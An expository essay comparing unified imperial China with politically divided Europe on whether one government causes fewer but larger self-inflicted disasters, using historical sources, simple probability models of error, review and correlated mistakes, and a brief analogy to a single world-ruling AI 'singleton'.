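# Divided States, Unified Empires and the Size of Government-Made Disasters

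## The claim and the terms it depends on

Historians and political theorists have long compared unified empires, in which one government rules most of a civilization, with political fragmentation, in which several independent governments divide a civilization or region among themselves. Imperial China is the standard example of a unified empire, and Europe since the fall of Rome is that of fragmentation. Most of this literature is about which arrangement made people richer. A smaller part is about disasters. The claim there is that one government over a whole civilization makes fewer ruinous mistakes than many rival governments would, but that each mistake does more damage because nothing outside that government limits the harm.

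The geographer Jared Diamond gives an example in *How to Get Rich*. During the Cultural Revolution, the political campaign that Mao Zedong began in 1966, a handful of leaders shut down schooling across all of China. That could not have happened across Europe, because no single government ruled it. If the French government had closed its schools, Italian schools would have stayed open.

### Three claims in one

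The example is persuasive partly because it runs together three claims that need different evidence.

One is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a region has ten states of equal population, and each government makes one ruinous mistake per century. Over a thousand years the region suffers a hundred disasters, each of which harms a tenth of its people. Under a single government that errs at the same rate, it suffers ten disasters, each of which harms everybody. The total harm is the same. The disasters are fewer and larger only because there are fewer governments to make mistakes and each one rules more people. Diamond relies on this reasoning when he discusses China's abandonment of its ocean-going fleets in the fifteenth century. He finds the decision ordinary, no odder than American isolationism in the 1930s. He thinks China was different because one emperor's order bound every shipyard in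 the country.

The arithmetic assumes that the ten governments make mistakes independently. If they follow the same ideology or copy one another, they may all fail in the same decade, and division then protects far fewer people. This tendency of several decision-makers to make the same mistake at the same time is called correlated error.

The stronger correction claim is that rival states help to stop or repair a failure once it has begun. Diamond's example is Columbus. In his telling, Italians, Frenchmen, the king of Portugal and two Spanish dukes all turned Columbus down before he reached the king and queen of Spain, who eventually paid for the voyage. A single emperor of Europe could have prevented the voyage with one refusal. (Diamond's order is muddled, since Columbus tried Portugal first, but the argument doesn't depend on it.) Neighboring states also offer exit, which means leaving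 a government's territory, with one's skills or capital, to live under another. Econlib, summarizing the economic historian Joel Mokyr, notes that European thinkers could flee a ruler who suppressed their ideas, while people in large unitary states had little option to leave.

If rivals correct failures, division lowers the total harm, which the arithmetic alone never does. But a rejected voyage or a banned book is easy to correct, because someone can take the idea across a border. A starving village usually can't move, and a good harvest in a neighboring state helps only if the villagers' own government admits that there is a shortage. Evidence that rivalry rescued inventions is therefore weak evidence that it would have shortened a famine.

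Finally, some writers hold that unified or centralized governments make worse decisions. David Hume, in *The Rise of Arts and Sciences* (1742), argued that large states under one powerful person "soon become absolute". He reasoned that an act of violence in a large state falls first on some distant part, and the majority takes no notice. Discontented provinces don't know one another's intentions, so each is afraid to rebel alone. Subjects who never see their prince revere him. In a small state, everybody hears of an injustice at once and knows the ruler's weaknesses. If the single government in the example above erred ten times as often as each small state, the region would suffer a hundred disasters that harmed everybody, and unity would lose its advantage of having fewer disasters.

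To test the arithmetic, a historian mainly needs to know how many people each government ruled and whether governments failed at the same time. Testing the correction claim requires cases in which a neighbor shortened another state's disaster. Testing the claim about bad decisions requires error rates per government, which can't be worked out from a list of the worst disasters in each region.

### What counts as a disaster

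A centrally imposed disaster is a large harm to a population caused mainly by its own government's orders. The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward is an example. The term excludes the Black Death, the Mongol conquests, and the hunger that spreads when a dynasty falls and nobody can keep order.

The word "main" matters because a disaster can have several causes. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) note in *Unified China and Divided Europe* that the Xin dynasty (AD 9–23) fell after a costly campaign against the nomads and massive flooding along the Yellow River set off a civil war. A government's order, a foreign enemy, a flood and a collapsing state all contributed to the deaths, so classifying them by main cause requires judgment.

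The definition also leaves out wars between states, which are a large part of the harm fragmentation causes. In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) credits competition between nations with much scientific and technological progress, but calls it "a knife-edge problem" and gives August 1914 as the example of how it goes wrong. Counting only centrally imposed disasters would make the divided region look better than it is. A fair comparison has to count wars between states separately and consider both tallies.

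### Unity, central control and personal rule

"Unified", "centralized" and "despotic" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A unified empire is one government over most of a civilization, even if it has little control over daily life. Central control is the extent to which officials at the top make the decisions inside a state, so a small state can have much more of it than a unified empire.

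In passages of *Escape from Rome* quoted in Heller's *Systemic Inter-State Fragmentation Enabled the European Miracle*, the historian Walter Scheidel describes traditional empires as "capstone" states. A ruling elite sat on top of many local communities and held them together, but was unable or unwilling to reach far into them. Army sizes give a rough idea of how much a government could draw from its society. *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, Koyama's 2021 review of Scheidel's book, puts the army of Qing China in 1700 at 800,000 men, about 0.5 percent of the population. Sweden, with about a hundredth as many people, had 120,000 men under arms in 1707, or 8.5 percent of its population.

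Unchecked personal rule is also a separate matter, as Hume saw despite his general suspicion of large states. In a footnote he called the Chinese government a pure monarchy but "not, properly speaking, absolute". He reasoned that the emperors had few dangerous neighbors and so had let their army decay until it could not put down a general revolt, and that fear of revolt made them hold provincial governors to general laws. Hume was wrong about the neighbors, as the Mongols and Manchus had shown, but his distinction holds because a ruler with no rival abroad may still have reason to fear his subjects.

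Mao's China was unified, had a party organization that reached into villages and schools, and placed very few checks on Mao himself. We therefore can't tell from Diamond's example which of these features led to the school closures. Qing China was also unified, but an emperor who wanted to close every village school would have struggled to find enough officials to do it.

### Frequency and severity

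Frequency means how often a disaster happens anywhere in the region under comparison. Severity means the share of the whole region's population that one disaster kills or harms. Using the region's population as the denominator, instead of the state's, can change which disaster ranks as larger. The Khmer Rouge government killed roughly a fifth of Cambodia's people, or more, between 1975 and 1979. The Great Leap Forward famine killed many times as many people, but a much smaller share of China's population. The Cambodian disaster was therefore larger as a share of the state's population, but the Chinese famine was larger as a share of the region's, because Cambodia was a small part of Southeast Asia and its dead came to less than one percent of the people who lived there.

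Raw death counts tend to rank disasters higher if they happened in populous countries or recent centuries, because the same proportional loss kills more people in a larger population. Measuring deaths as a share of the population removes both distortions, but it gives a death in a large country less weight than a death in a small one. Counts are the better guide to how much suffering a disaster caused, while shares are more useful for judging whether a civilization could recover and whether anyone was left unharmed to help.

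### Where the idea comes from

Hume's essay, which was about learning, argued that neighboring states in close contact check one another's errors of taste and reasoning, because national jealousy stops each from accepting the others' authorities too easily. He noted that the French took up Descartes's philosophy with enthusiasm and other Europeans found its weak points. China was one vast empire with one language and one law, so a teacher such as Confucius met no such resistance, and Hume thought this was one reason its sciences progressed slowly. Six years later, in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu applied the contrast to government. He argued that the wide plains of Asia produced great empires that only despotism could hold together, while Europe's natural divisions produced states of moderate size that could be governed by law.

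Neither had much evidence to work from. In *'One vast empire'*, Dodds (2018) describes Scottish Enlightenment references to China as few and fragmentary. Céline Spector raises the suspicion that Montesquieu's Asia is partly a myth that serves to make Europe look superior.

Edward Gibbon came closer to the argument about disasters. In a passage of his history of Rome that Liberty Fund reprints, he wrote that the fortunes of individual European kingdoms would rise and fall, but that "these partial events cannot essentially injure our general state of happiness". If one kingdom were ruined, the damage would be limited because the others would carry on.

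The modern versions mostly set out to explain economic growth. Eric Jones published *The European Miracle* in 1981 and Diamond published *Guns, Germs, and Steel* in 1997. Mokyr won half of the 2025 economics prize for identifying "the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress", according to the Nobel Prize's *Joel Mokyr* (2025). In his 2019 book, Scheidel tried to explain why the industrial world began in northwestern Europe, and concluded that "competitive fragmentation of power" was the one essential condition. Diamond thought an intermediate degree of division was best for innovation, because he saw that India was more fragmented than Europe but less inventive.

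Jones and Hilton Root are partial exceptions. Jones did compare disasters, but he was interested in their economic effects. In a review of his book, the blogger Lorenzo (2009) highlights his point that European disasters tended to destroy labor and spare capital. Root compares China's network, which had a single hub, with Europe's, which had many, and asks how well each withstood periods of upheaval. Still, failing to industrialize is not the same as suffering a centrally imposed disaster, so the growth literature can't simply substitute for evidence about famines and purges. Mokyr touched on famines in Conversations with Tyler's *Joel Mokyr on Clans, Corporations, and a Culture of Growth* (2026), guessing that China probably didn't have many more than Europe.

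### How unified China was, and how divided Europe

Ko and colleagues compare China proper, the farming country south of the Great Wall and east of the Tibetan mountains, with western Europe. The two areas are similar in size, at 2.8 million and slightly more than 2.5 million square kilometers. Between AD 0 and 1800, a single authority ruled China proper for 1,008 years, or 56 percent of the period, so "unified China" describes a strong tendency with nearly eight centuries of exceptions. In Europe, no ruler after Rome kept a large part of the continent united for more than a few decades. Ko and colleagues count 37 European states in the year 600, 61 in 900 and 114 in 1300.

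The European figures depend on what counts as a state. Diamond put the number of states in fourteenth-century Europe at 1,000. Ko and colleagues took their figures from a historical atlas that records sovereign states at hundred-year intervals, and they acknowledge that the Holy Roman Empire alone may have contained as many as 1,000. On either count, Europe had far more governments than China.

The contrast is also more recent than it seems. *Geography and Chinese History*, a post on Tanner Greer's blog The Scholar's Stage, points out that by the late sixth century, when the Sui dynasty reunited the country, Chinese civilization had spent more years divided than united. In the year 500, an observer could have said that Europe had the longer history of unified empire.

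Scholars disagree about why China and Europe diverged. Diamond credits geography, because mountains, peninsulas and islands broke Europe up while two great river systems tied China together. Critics reply that China is more mountainous than Europe. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2020) simulated the growth of states on real terrain and found that the location of mountains matters more than their extent. Europe's mountains separate several fertile cores, while China's leave one great northern plain intact. In the model, either the terrain or the pattern of fertile land was enough to produce a unified China and a divided Europe. Koyama also discusses the Catholic Church, which played European rulers against one another. *China Was Never an Empire of the Mind*, from The Scholar's Stage, stresses the local tax and administrative systems that survived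 each Chinese collapse but were lost in western Europe.

Ko and colleagues themselves emphasize the nomads of the Eurasian steppe, whose attacks came from one direction and were too heavy for small states to withstand. They estimate that each additional nomadic attack per decade raised the long-run probability of Chinese unification by 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points. This explanation complicates the argument about disasters more than the others do, because if the threat from the steppe both pushed China toward unity and brought on its worst wars, unity and huge losses would go together even if unity had caused none of the losses.

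### Singletons and AI guardians

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, such as a state or an AI. An AI guardian is a single highly capable AI system that holds lasting power to protect humanity from catastrophe. If no one could overrule it, it would be a singleton. The usual alternative is a multipolar world, in which several states, companies or AI systems hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest.

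Nobody has ever lived under a singleton, so people who want evidence about one turn to the closest historical precedent, a government that ruled most of a civilization for centuries. The hope for a guardian resembles the old case for empire, that a single power could end wars among rivals. The fear is that a single bad order would reach everyone. The Chinese precedent may understate this danger, because even the Ming emperors had foreign neighbors, and some of their subjects escaped overseas. Under a guardian of the whole world, people would have no other country to flee to, and none where they could see a different policy working.

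## What simple models predict

An invented region of ten states with equal populations can illustrate the arithmetic claim. In any decade, each king has a 5 percent chance of ordering a policy that kills 10 percent of his subjects, and each king's chance is independent of what the others do. The numbers are round to keep the sums easy, and none of them comes from history.

### Ten kings and one emperor

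The chance that all ten kings get through a decade without a disaster is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60 percent. Disaster strikes at least one state in the other 40 percent of decades. In about four out of five of those decades, it strikes only one state, and the region loses 1 percent of its people. The chance that all ten states fail in the same decade is about one in ten trillion.

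If one emperor ruled the same people and was exactly as fallible as each king, disaster would strike in only 5 percent of decades, but it would kill 10 percent of the whole population. The expected loss is 0.5 percent of the population per decade in both cases, but the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results typically fall from their average, is about 0.7 percent under the kings and 2.2 percent under the emperor.

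The emperor in this example is no more foolish or cruel than the kings, so finding that China had fewer and bigger disasters than Europe would not by itself show that Chinese emperors were worse rulers. An emperor who was slightly better than the kings would still be more volatile. To match their standard deviation, he would have to fail about a tenth as often as a king does, or roughly once in 2,100 years.

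The economist Raaj Sah makes the same point with investment managers in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (1991). A society splits its wealth equally among managers drawn from the same pool, who act independently. If it uses fewer managers, its future wealth has the same average but varies more. The managers stand for anyone with significant authority over a society, such as planners, senior officials and political leaders. A society with one such person may get a Lee Kuan Yew, whom many people credit with Singapore's success, or an Idi Amin, who ruined Uganda.

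The managers in Sah's model could all work for the same government. The result is steadier when more people decide independently, so an empire that left most decisions to its provincial governors would have some of the safety of separate states.

Defenders of central rule reply that a society with few decision-makers will take more trouble to choose good ones. Sah gives the Chinese civil service examinations as the leading example. He accepts that selection by merit is better than bribery or nepotism but doubts that it can remove the problem. Candidates learn to pass the test with coaching, and the test changes more slowly than the abilities the society needs. With many decision-makers, some are likely to have the right abilities by luck.

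The example also treats each decade as independent of the last, although bad rulers tend to leave bad successors. Sah and Stiglitz found in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986) that the quality of managers varies more over time if fewer people make the appointments. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an organization has two posts, and that a good manager picks a good successor 80 percent of the time and a bad one does so 40 percent of the time. If each manager names his own successor, both managers are bad 11 percent of the time and both are good 44 percent of the time. If one of them fills both posts, those figures rise to 15 and 48 percent. The effect is modest here, but it is in the same direction as the rest of the arithmetic.

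### Copied mistakes

The kings so far have made their mistakes independently. Real rulers read the same books and admire the same successful neighbor, and several communist governments copied Soviet collective farming. Let *r* be the correlation between the losses of any two states, so that 0 means that they fail independently and 1 means that they always fail together. If there are *N* equal states, the variance of the region's loss (the square of the standard deviation) is

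variance under a single ruler × [1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*)*r*]

The formula follows from treating the region's loss as the average of *N* state losses. The 1/*N* term is what averaging leaves of each state's own bad luck, and it shrinks as the number of states grows. The other term comes from pairs of states that fail together, and adding more states doesn't reduce it.

With ten states and *r* = 0.5, the bracket comes to 0.55. The standard deviation under the kings rises from 0.7 to about 1.6 percent, much closer to the emperor's 2.2. Ten such states are only as steady as 1.8 independent ones. Even the 114 states that Ko and colleagues count in Europe in 1300 would be no steadier than two independent states if their mistakes were that strongly correlated. Lowering *r* from 0.5 to 0.1 would improve the region's safety far more than dividing it into another hundred states.

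A correlation alone may not show what the bad decades look like, so it helps to specify how the copying happens. Suppose that in a random half of all decades the ten kings follow the same adviser and succeed or fail together, while in the other half each follows his own. The correlation between any two kings' outcomes is then exactly 0.5.

| Who rules | Decades with a disaster | Expected loss per decade | Standard deviation | Chance per decade of losing 10% of everybody |
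|---|---|---|---|---|
| One emperor | 5% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 5% |
| Ten independent kings | 40% | 0.5% | 0.7% | almost nil |
| Ten kings who share an adviser half the time | 23% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 2.5% |

Copying makes disasters in the divided region rarer and larger, just as unification does. The catastrophe that was almost impossible under independent kings now happens once in 400 years on average, half as often as under the emperor. But even if the kings always fail together, the divided region is no more volatile than the empire.

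### War and the point of no return

Kings also fight one another. Suppose the divided region has a general war in 5 percent of decades and each war kills 4 percent of the population. The region's expected loss then rises from 0.5 to 0.7 percent per decade, so unity saves lives on average. The added loss should be a net figure, because empires have civil wars and frontier wars of their own. Any net loss from war favors unity, because the two arrangements had the same expected loss before war was included.

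The ranking by volatility is harder to overturn. If these wars are included and occur independently of the kings' other mistakes, the standard deviation under division is about 1.1 percent, still half of that under the emperor. Each war would have to kill about 9.5 percent of the whole region's population for division to be as volatile as unity. Empires face the same trade-off in Ko and colleagues' model. They avoid wasteful competition between states but suffer more from large shocks.

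Steadiness by itself gives the divided region only a small advantage. If neither region ever made up its losses, then after a thousand years with the average number of disasters, the unified region would have 59 percent of the people it would otherwise have had (five losses of 10 percent), and the divided region would have about 60 percent (fifty losses of 1 percent). Wars that killed one extra person in 4,000 each decade in the divided region would cancel the difference.

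Steadiness matters much more if there is a level of loss from which the region can't recover. Sah considers a society whose performance collapses once its stock of physical and human capital falls below some minimum. One bad dictator can push the stock below that minimum within a few periods, and the damage lasts for many more, even if central decision-making is otherwise efficient. If the limit in the invented region is a loss of 8 percent in one decade, the chance of ruin within a century is 40 percent under the emperor, 22 percent under the kings with the shared adviser, and about one in 60 million under independent kings.

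A recovery limit can also count against division. If losing even 1 percent of its people in a decade would make the region collapse, the independent kings would reach that limit in 40 percent of decades and the emperor in only 5 percent. With the limit at 2 percent, the kings still reach it more often than the emperor, in almost 9 percent of decades, because two of them sometimes fail together. At 3 percent, they reach it in about 1 percent of decades, and division becomes safer. So a limit helps the case for division only if the region can survive two states failing in the same decade. If the region can survive losing more than 10 percent of its people, the limit makes no difference, because neither the emperor nor the kings can cause a loss that large in one decade.

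### Who has to say yes

The example gives every ruler a fixed rate of error. In practice a disaster often begins as a proposal, and the number of people who have to approve it affects how often bad proposals go ahead. Sah describes two ways of arranging reviewers, which he and the economist Joseph Stiglitz had modeled in the 1980s. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval from one reviewer and then from a second. In a polyarchy, either reviewer can launch a project alone, without knowing whether the other has already rejected it.

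Suppose each reviewer independently passes good projects with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.3. The hierarchy passes 64 percent of good projects (0.8 × 0.8) and 9 percent of bad ones (0.3 × 0.3). The polyarchy rejects a project only if both reviewers do, so it passes 96 percent of good projects (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) and 51 percent of bad ones (1 − 0.7 × 0.7).

Whether a hierarchy or a polyarchy does better depends on how much bad projects lose relative to what good ones gain. Take 100 good projects and 100 bad ones, and suppose that a bad project loses as much as a good one gains. The hierarchy's net gain equals that of 55 good projects, compared with 50 for a single reviewer and 45 for the polyarchy. If a bad project loses only half as much as a good one gains, the polyarchy does better, by about 70 to 60. If it loses ten times as much, both have a net loss, but the polyarchy's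 is sixteen times as large as the hierarchy's. The result also depends on how often reviewers pass bad projects. At equal stakes, the polyarchy would do better if they passed fewer than 20 percent of them, because they would then make more mistakes by rejecting good projects, which a second review can correct.

Columbus's project was in a polyarchy, since he could take it from court to court, and Sah gives more recent examples. When photocopying became possible, Xerox saw a market for it, but almost every other major office equipment company did not. Two economics journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's paper on pricing options, now a landmark in finance, before one of them accepted it. These ideas would have been less likely to succeed if there had been only one such company or journal. In all these cases failure would have done limited harm, since a bad photocopier ruins one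 company and a bad paper wastes some readers' time.

An empire, though, is a hierarchy only if someone in it can refuse a project. If the emperor proposes a project himself and no official dares to object, it has passed a single reviewer, who in this example approves 30 percent of bad projects. Unity protects against bad projects only if the empire has real internal checks, and a small kingdom can have those too.

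The required number of approvals should rise with the harm a bad project can do. Under Sah's rule, a committee accepts a project once it has enough approvals to make its expected value positive. If a project is initially as likely to be good as bad, two approvals out of two raise the probability that it is good to 88 percent. That is plenty for an ordinary investment but far too low if failure would do a hundred times as much harm as success would do good. In that case, the project would need five approvals out of five from reviewers like these.

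That calculation, too, assumes independence. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models voting in which each member's judgment mixes a factor that all members share with individual noise. In that model, a majority of correlated voters keeps making some mistakes however many voters there are. If bad proposals produce more shared error than good ones do, unanimous approval can even be weaker evidence of quality, because a shared error can also make everyone agree. A court full of like-minded ministers therefore adds little to the emperor's own opinion.

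### When one bad project harms everybody

In the ten kingdoms, a polyarchy's tendency to pass bad projects is tolerable because each one harms only a tenth of the people. That protection disappears if a disastrous project kills 10 percent of the whole region, as an escaped pathogen might. If each king still has a 5 percent chance per decade of such a project, a catastrophe strikes in 40 percent of decades, and the expected loss is at least 4 percent of the region's people per decade. Under an emperor with the same 5 percent chance, the expected loss is 0.5 percent, so unity is at least eight times safer in this case.

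*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations in which several agents can each launch an initiative that affects everyone. All of them want the common good, but their estimates of the initiative's value contain random errors. If each acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic agent decides for all of them. In one of the paper's imagined cases, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles. Nineteen decide against it and the twentieth goes ahead. In a real case, the Australian landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859. Many others could have introduced wild rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

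If each of *N* agents has probability *p* of mistaking a harmful initiative for a good one, the probability that at least one of them launches it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The same formula gave the 40 percent of decades with a disaster in the ten kingdoms, and the curse adds only the assumption that the harm crosses borders.

Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which an initiative's true value is −1 and agents' errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent wrongly goes ahead 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50 percent with four agents and 82 percent with ten. Better intentions wouldn't lower these chances, because none of the agents is selfish.

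Several of the paper's remedies leave the agents separate. The agents can share information before acting. An agent who can't consult the others can consider what the initiative would be worth if they had all looked at it and declined, and require a higher estimate before acting. In one version of the model, the right minimum estimate is zero for an agent on his own, 0.54 for each of two agents and 1 for each of four. Reviewers in Sah's polyarchy should be stricter for much the same reason, since others have already rejected some of the projects that reach them.

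Agents can also remove the bias toward action by letting one of them decide for all, whether they use an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, or give all authority to one government. Neither arrangement guards against the errors of whoever decides. A majority vote does better. With five agents and the numbers above, a harmful initiative goes ahead 58 percent of the time if anyone can launch it, 16 percent if one agent decides for all and 3 percent if it needs a majority. The curse is therefore a good argument for joint decisions about dangers that cross borders, but a weak one for giving one government all the authority.

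A veto creates the opposite problem. If a useful measure needs the consent of all ten kings, and each recognizes a good measure 80 percent of the time, it passes only 11 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and mention treaties that every signatory must ratify. Division can therefore lead to too much action when any state can act alone and too little when all of them must agree.

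Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics of the curse but argues that institutions already contain much of the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because many later stages exist to catch dangers. This system is a polyarchy for proposing ideas, followed by a hierarchy for approving them. Armstrong thinks the curse is serious for rare extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where no such stages exist. One of his examples is leaded gasoline, which spread in the 1920s, when governments were badly equipped to control pollution.

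Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries, and that a rule of conformity might not have improved history overall. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, goes further, arguing that in most fields lone action does far more good than harm. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. These are good reasons not to apply the rule to science or dissent, but they have little bearing on projects that could kill a tenth of all people, where one failure can outweigh many successes.

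The comparison between empires and rival states therefore depends largely on the type of disaster. Division limits the harm when a king starves his peasants or closes his schools, because the damage mostly stops at the border, but a plague he releases can spread to other states. Most of the disasters in the historical argument are domestic, which is one reason the Chinese and European record looks more favorable to division than a record of pandemics would.

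### Trials inside one state

An emperor can try a new policy in one province and wait before imposing it everywhere. *Coordination and Experimentation in M-Form and U-Form Organizations* (Qian, Roland and Xu, 2005) explains why some unified organizations can do this and others can't.

The models' predictions depend on how the organization divides its work. In an M-form (multi-divisional) organization, each unit does everything needed for its own product or region. In a U-form (unitary) organization, each unit does one job for the whole. For example, a truck company may want to try a new transmission that works only with a modified engine. If one division builds a complete line of trucks, its manager can match the parts and test them on that line alone. If one department makes all the engines and another all the bodies, headquarters has to coordinate the change through reports that may be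 wrong. In the model, a U-form organization that changes one department at a time always does worse than one that changes everything together, because it has to match new parts to old ones and then match them again when the other departments change.

A trial has a cost as well as a benefit, since a good reform reaches the other regions later. Let *R* be the organization's output per period, *C* the cost of setting up the reform everywhere, and δ the weight of the next period relative to this one. Let *s* be the share of the gain that survives poor coordination between the regions in the first period. In the version with two regions, starting with one of them is better if the reform's chance of success is below

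(*C* + *Rs*) / (δ*C* + 2*Rs*)

This is always above one half. With invented values of *R* = 1, *C* = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and *s* = 1, it is 61 percent. Below that, it is better to wait and see. There is also a range, about 8 to 14 percent with these values, in which a reform is worth trying in one region but not in both at once.

Trials greatly reduce the emperor's losses in the invented region. If he first tests every policy in one of ten provinces, the harm shows during the trial, and officials report it truthfully, a bad policy kills 1 percent of the empire's people and goes no further. His expected loss drops from 0.5 to 0.05 percent per decade and the standard deviation to 0.2 percent, both well below the figures for ten kings who don't run trials. Kings who tested policies in a tenth of their own kingdoms would get the same expected loss. If the trial misses half of the bad policies, the emperor's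 expected loss is still about 0.28 percent, but the empire loses 10 percent of its people in one decade out of forty.

Qian and colleagues support the model with farm reforms in the Soviet Union and China. Soviet agriculture was U-form. In the 1980s, any change in grain production involved at least seven ministries, and regional governments had no authority to coordinate them. In 1989, Mikhail Gorbachev's government let farmers across the whole country lease land for up to 50 years. China had organized its planning mainly by territory. Its return to household farming began in the late 1970s in a couple of counties in Anhui and Sichuan, out of more than 2,000 nationwide. The share of rural households that farmed for themselves was about 14 percent in 1980, 45 percent in 1981 and 80 percent in 1982. By 1984 it was above 98 percent, and the central government formally abandoned collective farming.

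Self-contained regions are less efficient because they duplicate work and specialize less. Soviet steel output rose from 14.5 million tons in 1947 to 102 million in 1967. Chinese output rose from a similar level, 13.3 million tons in 1969, to 61.6 million in 1989. The Soviet structure seems to have done better at a task whose methods are already known, although two countries in different decades make a rough comparison.

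The farm reforms show that a unified government can keep some of the benefits of division, but not that it will. A ruler who can run trials doesn't have to, and in 1958 China's leaders spread people's communes across the countryside within months. The model also assumes that a failed reform lowers output for one period, after which the organization notices and drops it. That is reasonable for a bad truck or a bad pricing rule, but deaths from famine can't be reversed, and local officials who fear punishment may report a failed trial as a success. Officials in a neighboring kingdom have no such reason to flatter the emperor, so an outside comparison can be useful even to a state that runs its own experiments.

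### What the models take as given

None of these models can be used to show whether emperors make more mistakes than kings, because the error rates are assumed. The ten-state example assumes a 5 percent failure rate for both. The emperor's rate should be higher if Hume was right that rulers of large states escape correction, but lower if examinations or peace improve government. The degree of copying, the net harm from war and the point beyond which recovery is impossible are also assumptions, and small changes in them can reverse the ranking. Sah hopes this type of work "may generate some insights, if not positive predictions".

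The models are more useful for ruling out bad inferences, such as judging a region's safety by counting its states. If one of the ten states held half of the region's people and the other nine split the rest equally, the region would be only as steady as one with 3.6 equal and independent states. Many tiny principalities beside one large kingdom therefore offer less protection than they seem to.

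The number of states may also change. Chu, Peretto and Furukawa (2023), in *Evolution from Political Fragmentation to a Unified Empire in a Malthusian Economy*, model states that compete for land and whose populations grow when they have more land per person. The outcome depends on how much land a larger population can seize. If doubling its population lets a state hold twice as much land relative to a rival, its land per person doesn't fall as it grows, and an initial advantage compounds until one state holds all the land. If doubling its population brings less than twice the land, growth slows and several states survive. Mountains and other barriers to conquest make survival of several states more likely. Chu and colleagues apply the unification case to ancient China, where seven major states competed for more than two centuries until Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BC.

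## Two thousand years of population and war in China and Europe

The example of the ten kings and their emperor used invented death rates. Real ones are scarce for the centuries before censuses, but Ko and colleagues come closest to testing directly whether a unified region suffers larger losses. They built a model of how governments pay for defense, used it to predict how population should change, and compared the prediction with two thousand years of population estimates from China and Europe.

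### Defending a line

In the model, a continent is a straight line with people spread evenly along it. Invaders may attack from one end, as the steppe nomads attacked China, or from both, as Vikings, Arabs and Magyars attacked Europe. Each government chooses where to put its capital and how large an army to keep there. An attack of size *A* has strength *A* − *αt* at distance *t* from the frontier. An army of size *M* has strength *M* − *βt*² at distance *t* from its capital and costs *θM*², so each addition costs more than the last. The invaders stop where the army is at least as strong as they are, and everyone behind that point is safe.

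Rulers in the model care only about revenue, so they spend no more on defense than they need to prevent a revolt. The people overthrow their rulers if less than a certain share of the continent is safe, so a sole emperor who relies on his army alone protects exactly that share. If the danger comes from one side, he puts his capital at the edge of the protected zone closest to the danger and leaves the strip between it and the frontier exposed. Ko and colleagues think this explains why Chang'an or Beijing, both near the northern frontier, was the capital for 84 percent of the years China was unified between 221 BC and 1911. Under the Han dynasty, only about 4 percent of the population lived in the region around Chang'an.

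Two rival states each keep a large army, even if no outsider threatens them. Their border lies where their armies are equally strong, so a state that cut its army would lose land and taxpayers to the other. These armies are a waste in peacetime, but they also stop invaders, so the rivals often protect more people than an emperor would.

This example uses invented values to show how large these effects could be. Both *α* and *β* equal 1, *θ* is twice the continent's total tax revenue, and people revolt if less than 80 percent of the continent is safe. The "reach" of an attack is how far across the continent it would get if nobody resisted.

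| Attack | Cost of the empire's army (share of all revenue) | Area the empire protects | Cost of two states' armies (share of all revenue) | Area the two states protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One side, reach 30% | 2% | 80% | 25% | 92% |
| Both sides, reach 30% | 26% | 80% | 25% | 84% |
| One side, reach 80% | 72% | 80% | Frontier state goes bankrupt | – |

With a mild attack from one side, the empire spends far less, but the invaders do about five times as much damage. An attack from both sides eliminates those savings, because an army in the middle has to reach both ends. Distance severely handicapped premodern armies. The eleventh-century Chinese scholar Shen Kuo estimated that a soldier needed one porter for a march of 18 days and three for a march of 31. Ko and colleagues use this part of the model to explain why Rome and Charlemagne's empire broke up. A severe attack from one side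 favors the empire. The army needed to meet it costs 72 percent of the continent's revenue. The empire can afford that army, but the state on the frontier cannot, because it collects only half the continent's revenue.

An emperor can also prevent revolt by cutting taxes, which may be cheaper than defending another stretch of frontier. Rival states have no such reason to cut taxes if their armies already keep enough people safe. In peacetime the emperor's subjects keep more of their income, so in the model they have more children. When invaders come, more of his subjects are exposed. Ko and colleagues conclude that population should vary more in a unified continent with a severe threat on one side than in a divided continent with milder threats on two.

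This prediction combines two differences, the number of governments and the severity of the threat. In the first row of the table, the attack is the same for both, so the extra damage comes from unity alone. In China's history, the steppe linked the number of governments to the severity of the threat. The rulers in the model pick whatever army and tax rate bring in the most revenue. They never give a ruinous order, and all the harm comes from outside.

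### Who paid more tax

The prediction about taxes holds up well. In 1700, European governments collected an average of 52 grams of silver per person and the Chinese government collected 10. By 1780 the figures were 77 and 9, so the ratio had grown from about five to about eight. (Ko and colleagues write "roughly four times", which is less than their figures imply.) Silver may have bought more in China, so they also compare taxes with the cost of bare subsistence. In 1750, European taxes came to 27 percent of that cost and Chinese taxes to 6 percent. Taxes varied widely within Europe. In 1700, Spaniards paid 29 grams each and the Dutch paid 211.

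Safety from rivals is only one possible reason for China's low taxes. In *Violent Conflict and Political Development Over the Long Run*, Dincecco and Wang (2018) discuss another, that emperors could not supervise tax collectors across such a large territory. Greedy collectors could provoke a revolt, so emperors may have kept the official rate low to reduce the risk. Tokugawa Japan, also centralized but much smaller, had higher taxes. Because Chinese collectors took bribes, people paid more than the official revenue suggests.

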